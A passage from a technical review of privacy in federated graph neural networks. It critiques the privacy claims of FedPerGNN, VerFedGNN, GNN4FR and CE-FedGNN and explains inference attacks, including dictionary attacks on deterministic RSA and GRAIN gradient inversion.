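The error was lowest with no decoys and rose when phones used a few. It fell again with more decoys because the random gradients tended to cancel out in the average. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of decoys, and Wu and colleagues saw little benefit beyond 1,000 decoys.

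Finally, the phone limits the size of its gradient $g$, which is called clipping, and adds random noise to every entry:

$$\tilde g = \text{clip}(g, c) + \text{Laplace}(0, \lambda).$$

The threshold $c$ is 0.1, and the noise has an average size of $\lambda = 0.2$.

### Finding the neighbours

The second server's job is to find users who have rated the same film. The 2022 version works as follows.

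1. The learning server creates a pair of keys for RSA, a standard encryption method. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but decryption requires the private one. The server sends the public key to every phone.
2. Each phone encrypts the numbers of the films its owner has rated and sends them to the matching server, together with the owner's embedding.
3. The matching server looks for identical ciphertexts. If two users have one in common, it treats them as neighbours and sends each phone the other's embedding, without a name.
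4. Each phone adds the new neighbours to its local graph and uses them in later rounds of training.

Phones repeat this exchange periodically. After the first exchange, a user's embedding starts to reflect their neighbours' tastes, so the next exchange brings in data from further away in the graph. Three exchanges gave the lowest error, and the first two brought most of the improvement. The 2021 version had a single exchange, after the second of its three passes through the data.

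The versions also differ in how the phone links a neighbour. In the 2021 version, it links the neighbour directly to the phone's owner and leaves out the film they share, to protect against malicious participants. In the 2022 version, it links the neighbour to that film, so the matching server has to indicate which film it is.

### Error rates on six datasets

Wu and colleagues simulated the system on six public datasets and measured the root mean square error, the typical gap between predicted and actual ratings. Ratings run from 1 to 100 in the Yahoo dataset and go up to 5 in the others.

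| Dataset | Best centralised method | FedMF | FedGNN (2021) | FedPerGNN (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flixster | 0.943 | 1.059 | 0.989 | 0.980 |
| Douban | 0.732 | 0.817 | 0.790 | 0.775 |
| Yahoo | 20.4 | 22.2 | 21.1 | 20.7 |
| MovieLens 100K | 0.906 | 0.948 | 0.920 | 0.910 |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.830 | 0.872 | 0.848 | 0.839 |
| MovieLens 10M | 0.778 | 0.841 | 0.803 | 0.793 |

FedPerGNN's error is 0.4% to 5.9% higher than that of the best centralised method. It beats FedMF, which does not use neighbours, by 3.8% to 7.5%. Wu and colleagues report this improvement as 4.0% to 9.6%, but in their table that range matches the comparison with FCF, a slightly weaker federated method.

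### A budget of 1 and a budget of 3

Wu and colleagues reported a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 1$ in 2021 and $\varepsilon = 3$ in 2022, with the same threshold and noise. On paper, the newer system's guarantee is much stronger, even though its larger $\varepsilon$ makes it seem less private.

When a phone adds Laplace noise of scale $\lambda$ to every entry of a vector, $\varepsilon$ equals $\Delta/\lambda$, where $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two vectors, summed over all entries. The 2021 version clips by the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the size of the largest entry. Each entry can then differ by up to 0.2, which gives $\varepsilon = 0.2/0.2 = 1$ per entry. But each film's embedding has 256 entries, so $\varepsilon$ is 256 for one film's gradient, and the upload covers more than 1,000 films.

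The 2022 version clips by the $L_1$ norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Any two uploads can then differ by at most 0.2 in total, so $\varepsilon = 1$ covers everything a phone sends in one round. Wu and colleagues multiply this by three to get a total budget of $\varepsilon = 3$ for three passes through the data. A phone that the server picks more than three times would exceed that budget.

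The model seems unlikely to learn much under the stricter rule. An upload contains more than 256,000 entries whose absolute values may sum to at most 0.1, while the noise added to each entry has an average size of 0.2. Averaging over 128 phones would reduce the noise only about elevenfold. Yet the 2022 errors are lower than the 2021 errors on all six datasets. The software may have clipped smaller pieces of the upload separately, but then the privacy budget for a whole upload would be higher than 3.

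The budget also applies only to the gradients. In the published protocol, phones send their users' embeddings to the matching server without noise. In the 2022 version, they also send final embeddings to the learning server so that it can make recommendations. If a server can predict someone's ratings to within about one star, its operator can learn a good deal about that person's taste, even if the server has never received a rating.

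### Trust in the matching server

Neither server can decrypt the film numbers alone, because only the learning server has the private key and only the matching server receives the ciphertexts. In 2021, Wu and colleagues wrote that the matching server did not need to be trusted, though they assumed in a footnote that the two servers would not collude. In 2022, Wu and colleagues called it a trusted server and listed among the system's limitations the "somewhat strong" assumption that it is trusted and does not collude. Later papers, including *Far From Sight, Far From Mind* (2025), have kept this description.

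Both versions warn that if the servers exchanged the private key and the list of films, they could read everyone's viewing history. But the matching server can read it alone, because of the kind of encryption that matching requires.

In a toy version of RSA with the public key (33, 3), a phone encrypts a film number $m$ by computing $m^3$ and keeping the remainder after division by 33.

| Film number | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
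|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | 8 | 27 | 31 | 26 | 18 |

Ann has rated films 2 and 5, and Bob has rated films 5 and 6. Ann's phone sends 8 and 26, and Bob's sends 26 and 18. The matching server receives 26 from both phones, so it makes Ann and Bob neighbours.

This works only if the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same film always produces the same ciphertext. RSA software normally adds random data to a message before encrypting it, so film 5 would look different each time and the server would find no match. Wu and colleagues noted that the server could not match film numbers encrypted by many salted methods, which mix in random data. They called their own choice homomorphic encryption, a term for schemes that allow computation on ciphertexts. Plain RSA fits that description, since multiplying the ciphertexts of 2 and 3 gives 8 × 27, which leaves remainder 18, the ciphertext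 of 2 × 3. But most modern homomorphic schemes are randomised and would make matching impossible.

Because the encryption is deterministic, anyone with the public key and the list of film numbers can build the table above. The matching server can encrypt every film number, look up 8 and 26, and learn that Ann rated films 2 and 5. Every phone has the public key, so the server's operator could get it by installing the app. For the largest MovieLens dataset, the table would take 10,677 encryptions, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. A longer key would not help, because the attack doesn't break the key.

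This attack follows directly from the published protocol, although Wu and colleagues say the matching server can infer nothing private because it lacks the private key. No step of the protocol uses that key, so the viewing histories would be just as exposed if the learning server deleted it.

Cryptographers had already described this limit. *Deterministic and Efficiently Searchable Encryption* (Bellare, Boldyreva and O'Neill, 2006) defined the strongest privacy that deterministic public-key encryption can offer, for use in fast search of encrypted databases. *On Notions of Security for Deterministic Encryption* (Boldyreva, Fehr and O'Neill, 2008) used a slightly weaker definition, under which ciphertexts reveal nothing about the messages as long as each message is hard to guess in advance, even for someone who knows the others. That guarantee does not cover film numbers from a public catalogue,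 because they are easy to guess.

Non-collusion between the servers is therefore not enough to protect FedPerGNN's users. They also have to trust the matching server's operator not to inspect the data it receives, and the two-server design was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

Even with better encryption, the design would need a suitable second operator. Using two servers takes little computation because neither has to do heavy cryptography. But a film company would have to find an outside organisation that would refuse to share data with it, and probably pay that organisation. Users could not check whether the two kept their promise not to share data, because an exchange of files between servers leaves no trace on a phone. Such arrangements are possible, as some organisations have run pairs of separate servers for other purposes.

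### An attack with fake accounts

Other participants can also exploit the matching. Mai and Pang (2023) demonstrated this in *Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network for Recommender System*, using an adaptation of FedPerGNN for companies that share customers but sell different items. The companies send encrypted customer numbers to the server, which gives each company the anonymous embeddings of the items that its customers have rated elsewhere.

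Suppose a film service wants to know which books its customers have read. It opens fake accounts at a partner bookshop and rates a single book from each one. The embedding it receives for each fake account must belong to the book rated from that account. The film service then searches for the same embedding among those it has received for real customers.

Mai and Pang tested this attack on MovieLens 1M. Every rating the attacker inferred was real (a precision of 1.00). The recall, or share of real ratings found, was 0.21 when the fake accounts covered 20% of the items, 0.49 at 50%, and 0.81 at 80%. The attacker therefore found nearly every rating of the items it had covered.

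A similar attack seems possible on the original system for phones. In the 2022 version, the matching server sends each phone the encrypted number of the film it shares with each neighbour. A fake phone that reported a rating for every film would receive the embeddings of all other users and the films each had rated, which it could identify because it had encrypted the film numbers itself. The lists would have no names, but an attacker who knew a few films that a friend had rated could probably find the friend's list.

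Even if the server limited how many films each phone may submit, an attacker could divide the catalogue among many fake phones and recognise the same user across them by the identical embedding. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the system may be vulnerable to large numbers of malicious phones but do not describe this attack.

### VerFedGNN's repair

Mai and Pang propose VerFedGNN, in which companies send each other weighted sums of item embeddings instead of the individual embeddings. Each sum covers the items that one shared customer has rated. If the customer has rated only one item, the sum would still reveal that item's embedding, so the company also multiplies its table of sums by a random matrix. In the main tests, this reduced the number of rows to a fifth. The receiver knows the matrix and uses it to reconstruct approximate sums.

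Mai and Pang prove that a receiver cannot calculate any exact entry of the original table, but an approximate value may be enough to identify an item. The approximation is rough, though, since by their formula the squared error of the reconstructed table is about five times the squared size of the original.

In the simulated attack, precision and recall both fell to 0.02 or less. However, the attacker tried only combinations of up to three items per company, to keep the computation manageable. The average user in MovieLens 1M has rated 166 films, so an attacker with more time or a better search method might do better.

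A server also averages the gradients of the shared parts of the model, and VerFedGNN protects these by random rounding. It replaces each entry $x$ with $r$ or $-r$, depending on its sign, with probability $|x|/r$, and otherwise with 0. If $r = 3$, an entry of 0.3 becomes 3 a tenth of the time and 0 the rest of the time, so the average is still 0.3. Mai and Pang state that this gives $(0, 1/r)$-differential privacy in each iteration. For $r = 3$, the definition becomes

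$$\Pr[M(S) \in U] \le \Pr[M(S') \in U] + \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

This privacy guarantee is weak even though $\varepsilon$ is 0, because $\delta$ is one third and should be tiny. A procedure that published a person's complete record a third of the time, and nothing otherwise, would satisfy it. Over ten iterations, that procedure would have a 98% chance of publishing the record at least once.

Even this weak guarantee does not hold for a whole gradient when each entry is clipped to between −0.5 and 0.5, as Mai and Pang did. If a gradient has ten entries, all equal to 0.5, there is an 84% chance that at least one will be positive after rounding. If all ten are −0.5, none can be positive. The two probabilities differ by 0.84, well above the guaranteed maximum of one third. As in the 2021 version of FedGNN, the stated figure applies to one entry at a time.

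The repair reduces accuracy only slightly. With one common type of GNN on MovieLens 1M, VerFedGNN's error was 0.915, compared with 0.911 for centralised training and 0.928 for the adapted FedPerGNN. When Mai and Pang replaced the rounding with Laplace noise at a stated $\varepsilon$ of 1, the error rose to 0.959, compared with 0.958 for a centralised method without a GNN.

### Recommenders with a single server

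*GNN4FR* (Wu, Pan and Ming, 2023) removes the need for the matching server by giving the phones a shared secret key. Each phone sends the server a public key, and the server forwards them all to one randomly chosen phone. That phone creates the secret key, encrypts it separately for every other phone, and sends the encrypted copies back through the server. All phones then encrypt their film numbers with the secret key. The server compares the ciphertexts and builds the complete graph of users and unnamed films.

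Before each layer of the GNN, every phone encrypts its user's current embedding and sends it through the server to the neighbours. Gradients return the same way, and the phones use secret sharing to hide their individual gradients for the films. Each phone can therefore do the same calculation as a central computer with all the data. On MovieLens 100K, the system's top five recommendations had a precision of 0.3816 and a recall of 0.1257, the same as LightGCN, the centralised model it reproduces. A lossless recommender from 2024 also matched its centralised counterpart.

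GNN4FR's server cannot build FedPerGNN's lookup table because it doesn't have the secret key. But it learns how many films each user has rated, how many users have rated each film, and which users have a film in common. Popularity may be enough to identify some films, since a ciphertext that appears far more often than any other probably belongs to the best-known film in the catalogue.

The phones also receive more information than in FedPerGNN. The server sends each phone its neighbours' user numbers and the films they have in common with its owner, so the neighbours are no longer anonymous.

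Every participant's phone has the secret key, so an operator who installed the app on one phone could decrypt everyone's film numbers and embeddings. A malicious server could get the key without a phone by adding its own public key to the list. The chosen phone would then encrypt the secret key for this imaginary participant. Wu, Pan and Ming describe no step in which phones check who owns the public keys.

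Other single-server designs give the server a less exact picture of the graph. According to *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025), users of FedHGNN send altered versions of their interactions, from which the server reconstructs an approximate graph. In GPFedRec, the server never receives the interactions. It builds a graph of users from the similarity between items, according to *Graph Federated Learning for Personalized Privacy Recommendation* (2025). The server then has no list of shared films, but its graph still shows which users have similar tastes.

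## CE-FedGNN: a transaction graph divided among banks

Unlike a film recommender, which has to discover which users are linked, banks already know which accounts are linked, because both banks involved in a payment keep a record of it. But neither bank can see the rest of the other's transaction graph, and money launderers can take advantage of this.

One common laundering pattern is a cycle, in which money passes through several accounts and returns to the first. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which account A sends $1,400 to C, C sends 1,200 Swiss francs to D, and D sends $1,100 back to A. A and C are at one bank and D is at another, so the first bank takes part in all three payments and could find the cycle alone.

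A second account at the other bank would hide part of the cycle. In the four-account example, suppose a1 pays a2, a2 pays b1, b1 pays b2, and b2 pays a1. Bank A has no record of the payment from b1 to b2, and bank B has no record of the payment from a1 to a2, so neither can see the whole cycle.

*Provably Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Graph Neural Networks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes CE-FedGNN, a system for graphs like this. The data are partitioned horizontally, with many edges between participants. Both banks know the time and amount of a payment between them, but each keeps its customers' features private.

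### Ignoring the missing neighbours or inventing them

The simplest approach is to drop the cross-participant edges and use federated averaging. Altman and colleagues tested the effect of this using decision-tree models and the 30 busiest banks in a simulation. Banks generally did better with a shared model than alone, and better still when they also shared their payment graphs. Longer training does not make up for the missing edges because, as *Learn Locally, Correct Globally* (2021) explains, participants without them minimise a different error from the one on the full graph.

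*Subgraph Federated Learning with Missing Neighbor Generation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) covers a harder case, in which nobody has a record of the links between participants. For example, patients of two hospitals may have met without either hospital knowing. The paper's system, FedSage+, generates the missing neighbours.

1. Each participant hides some of its own nodes, together with their links.
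2. It trains a generator to predict how many neighbours each remaining node has lost and what features they had, using the hidden nodes as the correct answers.
3. It sends part of the generator and its nodes' vectors to the other participants through the server. They find the real nodes in their own data that are closest to the generated ones, and return gradients that would bring the generated ones closer.
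4. It adds generated neighbours to its graph, and all participants train a GNN by federated averaging.

When the Citeseer citation graph was divided among ten participants, FedSage+ classified 73.9% of papers correctly, compared with 71.6% for federated averaging without invented neighbours, 75.6% for pooled training and 42.4% for participants working alone. Across four graphs, inventing neighbours reduced the average gap to pooled training from 2.11 to 1.28 percentage points, so most of the benefit came from sharing the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires extra communication and may create privacy problems. For example, the gradients in step 3 depend on real records.

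FedSage+ is poorly suited to detecting money laundering. An invented neighbour may resemble a typical customer of bank B, but it cannot show whether b1 passed the money on to b2. Banks also do not need to guess who their customers' neighbours are.

A third approach is to exchange embeddings before every layer, as in the general scheme that Bourgerie and colleagues describe. Traffic then grows with the number of accounts that have neighbours at other banks, and one slow bank can hold up all the others. *FedGCN* (2022) limits the traffic by exchanging sums of neighbours' features before training starts.

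### One round of CE-FedGNN

CE-FedGNN exchanges embeddings throughout training, but only once every $K$ steps.

1. The server sends each bank the current weights, an average gradient, and the latest vectors of the outside accounts its customers deal with.
2. Each bank picks a random batch of payments and a sample of the neighbours around them. It updates a moving average for each account involved.
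3. It computes a gradient, mixes it into a moving average of earlier gradients, and adjusts its weights. It carries out steps 2 and 3 $K$ times.
4. It sends the server its weights, its average gradient, and new vectors for accounts with neighbours at other banks. The server averages the weights and gradients, and replaces its stored copies of the vectors.

The moving average in step 2 is

$$\tilde H_v \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\tilde H_v + \gamma\, W\,\frac{1}{|N'(v)|}\sum_{u \in N'(v)} H_u,$$

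where $N'(v)$ is the sample of neighbours and $\gamma$ is the weight given to the newest value. The bank then applies the usual nonlinearity to $\tilde H_v$ to get the account's vector $H_v$.

If the current vectors in the earlier chain of four accounts are 1, 3, 5 and 7, bank A can use its copy of b1's vector to compute the correct mean for a2, which is 3, instead of the 1 it would get without the copy. If bank B's training moves b1's vector to 5.4 during the round, bank A continues to use 5 and gets a mean of 3 rather than 3.2 until the next exchange.

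The moving average also reduces errors from sampling. If bank A samples only one of a2's two neighbours at each step, its estimate jumps between 1 and 5. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a moving average of 3 rises only to 3.2 after an estimate of 5, then falls to 2.98 after an estimate of 1.

The published equations leave the first layer unclear. Taken literally, they would require b1's original features, which bank B is supposed to keep private.

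### The gradient at each end of a payment

The model classifies each payment as laundering or not. For the payment from a2 to b1, it averages the two accounts' vectors and applies a final layer to the result. Bank A cannot compute the full gradient because it has a copy of b1's vector but not the data used to compute it.

Each bank therefore computes the part for its own account and treats the other account's vector as a fixed number. Suppose the last layer has a single weight $\theta$, and that a2's vector is $3\theta$ and b1's is $5\theta$. Their average, $4\theta$, changes by 4 for each unit of change in $\theta$. Bank A counts only its own half of the average and gets 1.5, and bank B gets 2.5, which add up to the full 4. Guo and colleagues note that the banks must sample the payment equally often or correct for the difference.

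This works for payments between banks, but a payment from a1 to a2 raises another problem. In a two-layer GNN, a2's vector depends partly on b1's, so the weights also affect the prediction for this payment through b1. Bank A lacks the data to compute that effect, and bank B never sees the payment. Guo and colleagues do not explain how the banks would recover this part of the gradient.

### More steps, fewer exchanges

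Guo and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps, the average squared length of the gradient is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, while the number of exchanges grows as $T^{3/4}$. Halving the length of the gradient therefore takes 16 times as many steps but only 8 times as many exchanges. A gradient of zero means no small change in the weights would reduce the error much, although a very different set of weights might have a lower error.

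The proof requires both moving averages to change more slowly in longer training runs. In the experiments, however, each new gradient always made up 90% of its moving average, so they provide little evidence about the theorem. The main runs had 30,000 steps with an exchange every 32 steps, or about 940 exchanges. With an exchange every 1,024 steps, or about 30 in total, CE-FedGNN still outperformed the other methods on the two datasets tested.

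### Results on synthetic payments

Researchers can rarely get real payment data, and banks miss much of the laundering in it. Guo and colleagues therefore used data from AMLworld, a simulator built by Altman and colleagues. The simulator contains people, companies and banks, and some of its simulated criminals launder income from activities such as smuggling and extortion. It tracks the illegal money, so every payment has a correct label. About one payment in 800 is laundering in the high-rate datasets, and about one in 1,750 in the low-rate ones.

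The smallest dataset has 5.1 million payments between 515,088 accounts. Guo and colleagues divided the datasets among 4 to 32 participants. Altman and colleagues had picked the 30 busiest banks from the medium high-rate dataset, but Guo and colleagues split it among only six participants, so each participant must represent a group of banks.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of laundering payments found. A score of 1 is perfect. All the methods use PNA, a type of GNN that combines several kinds of neighbour aggregation. Swift-FedGNN trains on the full graph only occasionally.

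| Dataset | Each alone | Federated averaging | FedGCN | Swift-FedGNN | CE-FedGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rate, small | 0.441 | 0.543 | 0.565 | 0.575 | 0.662 |
| High rate, medium | 0.531 | 0.504 | 0.629 | 0.572 | 0.652 |
| High rate, large | 0.574 | 0.596 | 0.603 | 0.614 | 0.711 |
| Low rate, small | 0.140 | 0.156 | 0.173 | 0.200 | 0.266 |
| Low rate, medium | 0.247 | 0.261 | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.292 |
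| Low rate, large | 0.126 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.316 |

CE-FedGNN has the best score on every dataset, but it scores about 0.3 where laundering is rarer, which would mean many false alarms, many missed laundering payments, or both. The scores combine all kinds of laundering, so they do not show how many cycles across banks the system finds.

Guo and colleagues do not test the same model on pooled data. Altman and colleagues trained a PNA model on the whole graph, and it scored only 0.568 on the small high-rate dataset. Guo and colleagues gave their GNNs extra features that help to recognise laundering patterns, so comparing the two results does not show that dividing the data helps.

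It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from other banks' data. On the small high-rate dataset, exchanging vectors without moving averages raised the score of federated averaging only from 0.543 to 0.544. Adding the moving averages raised it to 0.662. On the medium low-rate dataset, exchanging vectors without moving averages reduced the score from 0.261 to 0.113. Guo and colleagues did not test moving averages of embeddings without exchanging vectors, so the moving averages alone might account for much of the gain.

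The results on citation graphs raise doubts about the comparison with other methods. With Cora divided among 16 participants, CE-FedGNN had an F1 score of 0.470 and FedSage+ had 0.188. Zhang and colleagues had reported an accuracy of 0.863 for FedSage+ on Cora with ten participants. The two studies used different measures and divided the graph differently, but the large gap between their FedSage+ scores suggests that the newer tests used a much harder setting or a poorly tuned version of FedSage+.

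### Why ordinary differential privacy fails for one account

Differential privacy works well for totals and averages over many people, because one person's data changes them only slightly. But bank A needs a separate vector for b1, which could take almost any value. Ordinary differential privacy would have to make all possible vectors nearly indistinguishable, which would remove the information bank A needs.

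CE-FedGNN's privacy extension adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_0$ to every entry of a shared vector. Guo and colleagues first scale the vectors to length 1 for their privacy analysis. If the banks share an account's vector $R'$ times, the $\varepsilon$ for two vectors at distance $\rho$ is

$$\varepsilon(\rho) = \min_{\alpha > 1}\left\{\alpha s + \ln\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) + \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha\delta}\right\}, \quad \text{where } s = \frac{R'}{2}\left(\frac{\rho}{\sigma_0}\right)^2.$$

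The number $\alpha$ has no meaning of its own, and one chooses the value that gives the lowest $\varepsilon$. The published figures for the small high-rate dataset match $R' = 200$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$.

Two vectors of length 1 can be up to 2 apart, if they point in opposite directions. With $\sigma_0 = 1$, the formula then gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 518, which provides practically no privacy guarantee. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to about 10 would require adding noise with a standard deviation of 13.6 to each entry, although the whole vector has length 1.

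### Metric differential privacy

Metric differential privacy gives more protection against telling similar inputs apart than against telling very different ones apart. With a distance $d$ between inputs $x$ and $x'$, it requires

$$\Pr[M(x) \in U] \le e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x') \in U] + \delta.$$

*Matching Under Metric Privacy* (2026) describes the aim as protecting precise values while allowing coarser information to be released. For example, a phone might reveal which city its owner is in but hide the street. The choice of distance determines what is protected. *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026) points out that a value of $\varepsilon$ needs to be given with the distance and its scale, since an $\varepsilon$ of 1 per metre is a much weaker guarantee than 1 per kilometre.

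Guo and colleagues measure the distance from each account's vector to its 50th nearest neighbour, where neighbours are accounts with similar vectors, whether or not they are linked. They then choose $\rho$ so that this distance is at most $\rho$ for 90% of accounts. For these accounts, the $\varepsilon$ in the table limits how well an observer can distinguish an account from any of the 50 most similar ones. The $\varepsilon$ values are for the small high-rate dataset, and each is the whole exponent at distance $\rho$.

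| Share of accounts covered | Distance $\rho$ | $\sigma_0 = 0.5$ | $\sigma_0 = 1$ | $\sigma_0 = 2$ | $\sigma_0 = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.053 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.147 | 25.0 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 0.279 | 63.3 | 23.4 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 0.891 | 424.7 | 131.6 | 45.3 | 12.9 |

These guarantees are much stronger than an $\varepsilon$ of 518, but an $\varepsilon$ of 10.1 still allows a result to be about 24,000 times more likely for one account than for a similar one. Accounts that resemble few others are the least protected, so an honest customer with unusual finances gets the weakest guarantee.

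Hiding an account among similar ones may not protect its owner. If all 50 similar accounts belong to people in debt, an observer can conclude that this customer is probably in debt. The guarantee also depends on the distance between vectors, so it sets no fixed limit on what they reveal about one payment or feature. A single large payment might move an account's vector a long way.

The calculation uses $R' = 200$ for every account, but random sampling is likely to pick busy accounts more often. If the banks shared an account's vector in all 940 or so rounds, the account's $\varepsilon$ at $\sigma_0 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.147$ would be about 28 instead of 10.

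In the accuracy tests, Guo and colleagues also limited the vectors to length 5, instead of scaling them to length 1 as in the privacy calculation. A vector of length 5 needs five times as much noise for the same protection. If the vectors reached this limit, the $\varepsilon$ of 10.1 would become about 96. Guo and colleagues report that moderate noise had little effect on accuracy and that CE-FedGNN remained competitive with federated averaging under fairly strong noise. These results do not show that it would be as accurate with the guarantees in the table.

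They also tried to reconstruct an account's features from its vector, assuming that the attacker knew some of the surrounding graph. The reconstruction error was larger than the typical distance between an account and the 1% of other accounts most similar to it. Vectors that combined more neighbours were harder to reverse. This is encouraging, but Guo and colleagues tested only one method of recovering features and did not try to recover payments.

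### The server's store of vectors

The privacy analysis assumes an honest-but-curious adversary who sees all messages between banks. It does not separately consider what the server's operator can see. *DG-CoLearn* (2026), another system in which the server passes on node embeddings, assumes a trusted server in its analysis of such attacks.

CE-FedGNN's server receives each bank's weights and average gradient separately. The privacy extension adds noise to the averages the server computes from these, so it does not hide any one bank's contribution from the server. The server also keeps a vector for every account with neighbours at other banks. Guo and colleagues do not specify whether a bank adds noise to these vectors before uploading them or the server adds it before passing them on. The noise would protect the accounts from the server's operator only if the banks added it.

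The server must also know which bank needs which vectors. If it sends b1's vector to bank A, its operator can conclude that b1 has dealt with one of bank A's customers. Across a whole banking system, these deliveries would give the operator a partial map of who deals with which bank, even if it could not read the vectors.

Secure aggregation could hide the individual weights and gradients, but not the vectors, which must reach other banks separately. Because the server does not compute with the vectors, bank B could encrypt b1's vector so that only bank A could decrypt it. This would need only standard encryption, but Guo and colleagues do not propose it. Bank A would still see the decrypted vector, so the noise would remain the only protection for bank B's customers against other banks.

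## GRAIN: what a server can reconstruct from graph gradients

Even if the banks in CE-FedGNN encrypted the vectors they exchange, the server would still receive each bank's weights and average gradient. Each bank computes these from its private records, and a server can sometimes reconstruct those records from a gradient, an attack called gradient inversion. *GRAIN* (Drencheva, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that this attack can recover every node and link in a participant's graph.

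### Dividing one gradient by another

A linear layer computes $z = Wx + b$ from an input $x$. The bias $b$ is a vector of constants that training adjusts along with the weights $W$. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the error $\ell$ with respect to the output $z$. If the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ rises by a small amount $t$, output $i$ rises by $t x_j$, and the error changes by $\delta_i x_j t$. So

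$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \delta\, x^\top \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \delta.$$

Suppose a bank trains on one customer, who has a balance of 3 and has made 5 payments. The layer has two outputs, and $\delta$ is (0.2, −0.1). The bank sends the server these gradients:

| Output | Weight for balance | Weight for payments | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
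| Second | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Dividing the first two numbers in either row by the third gives 3 and 5, the customer's full record. The server can do this without the label or the weights.

In a GNN, the input to this calculation comes from neighbour aggregation. *Gradient Inversion Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Sinha, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows what the division reveals for two common types. A graph convolutional network (GCN) combines a node's own vector with its neighbours' before applying the weights, so the server gets only the combination. GraphSAGE has separate weights for the node's own vector, so the server gets both the node's features and the mean of its neighbours' features. These results hold for one node and one layer. In a deeper network, the first layer also processes the node's neighbours, so its gradient mixes several inputs.

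### Several records at once

The gradient for several records is a sum, $\sum_k \delta_k x_k^\top$, so simple division no longer recovers each record. But each row of the gradient is still a weighted sum of the records, which limits the values the records can have.

Suppose a bank trains on two accounts with three yes-or-no features each, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the server receives the rows (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 4). The rows don't show how much each account contributed to them, but in both, the third number is the sum of the first two. The same must be true of the original records, because they are weighted sums of these rows. Of the seven possible records other than all zeros, only the two real ones pass this test.

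The test works only if there are fewer records than entries in each record. Three unrelated accounts would fill all three dimensions, and every combination would pass. DAGER, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, used this test to recover text.

### How GRAIN rebuilds a graph

GRAIN uses the test at every layer of a GNN. A node's vector after $l$ layers depends only on the part of the graph within $l$ steps of the node, so a server that guesses this part correctly can compute the vector and check it against the gradient of the next layer.

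1. The server lists possible nodes. For a molecule, these are combinations of features such as atom type, charge and number of bonds. It keeps those that pass the test on the first layer's gradient, adding a few features at a time because the full list would be too long.
2. It gives each remaining node every possible set of neighbours, using the node's number of links, which is one of its features. It computes the central node's vector for each set and tests it on the second layer's gradient.
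3. It joins these small pieces into larger ones that extend two steps from the centre, and tests them on the next layer. It also discards any piece that no other piece could complete.
4. It joins the remaining pieces until no node lacks a neighbour, merging nodes where necessary to form rings. It then computes the gradient that the finished graph would produce and compares it with the one it received. If they differ, it goes back and tries another combination.

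A match in the last step gives the server good evidence that it has found the real graph.

### Exact and partial reconstructions

Drencheva and colleagues tested GRAIN on molecules and on pieces of a citation graph and of a social network, mostly with two-layer GNNs whose vectors had 300 entries. Each GNN classified whole graphs. The table gives the share of graphs that GRAIN reconstructed exactly for a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

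| Data | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|
| Tox21 molecules | 68% | 75% |
| CiteSeer citations | 20% | 61% |
| Pokec social network | 15% | 79% |

Two earlier attacks that the team adapted to graphs reconstructed at most 2% of graphs exactly. The paper's figure of up to 85% partial reconstruction for molecules is an average similarity score, not a share of graphs. On two other sets of molecules, GRAIN reconstructed 36% and 38% of the graphs exactly from a GCN's gradients.

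GCNs leak less than GATs because their aggregation can make nodes indistinguishable. In a triangle with no other links, a GCN gives all three nodes the same combination of features, so the first layer's gradient reveals only the sum of their features. A GAT usually weights the neighbours differently for each node, so the nodes remain distinguishable.

GRAIN's success also depends heavily on graph size. Across the three sets of molecules, it used a GCN's gradients to reconstruct 82% of molecules with up to 15 atoms, 44% of those with 16 to 25, and 5% of larger ones. Many of the failures on large graphs came from a 15-minute time limit, so an attacker who allowed more time might do better. In the social network, GRAIN recovered 17 of 20 graphs with 25 to 30 people, but only 10 of 60 larger ones.

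When the GNN classified each atom instead of the whole molecule, GRAIN reconstructed 66% of Tox21 molecules exactly, but the researchers gave it the correct labels. They write that a known method can easily recover these labels, but *EC-LDA* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this method works only when the gradient comes from a single training example.

### What the server must know

GRAIN assumes an honest-but-curious server that knows the weights it sent out, the model's design, and the meaning and possible values of every feature. A real server would normally know all this, since participants have to prepare their data the same way.

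The other conditions are more restrictive. The features must be discrete, so that the server can list their values. The graph must have fewer nodes than the vectors have entries. Each gradient must come from one training step on one graph, which is the setting tested. The attack also assumes that each node's features include its number of links. Without that feature, exact reconstruction of CiteSeer graphs from a GAT fell from 61% to 32%. For citations and the social network, the attack also assumes that no two nodes have identical features. Without this assumption, the CiteSeer figure fell from 61% to 44%. A model that had already been trained leaked less than a new one. The attack recovered 49% of Tox21 molecules from a trained GCN, compared with 68% from a new one.

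Drug companies that train together on confidential molecules could meet these conditions. A bank is much less exposed to GRAIN, because balances can take almost any value and its graph may have hundreds of thousands of accounts. It would be more exposed if it grouped feature values into a few categories and trained on very small pieces of the graph.

### Guessing a graph and adjusting it

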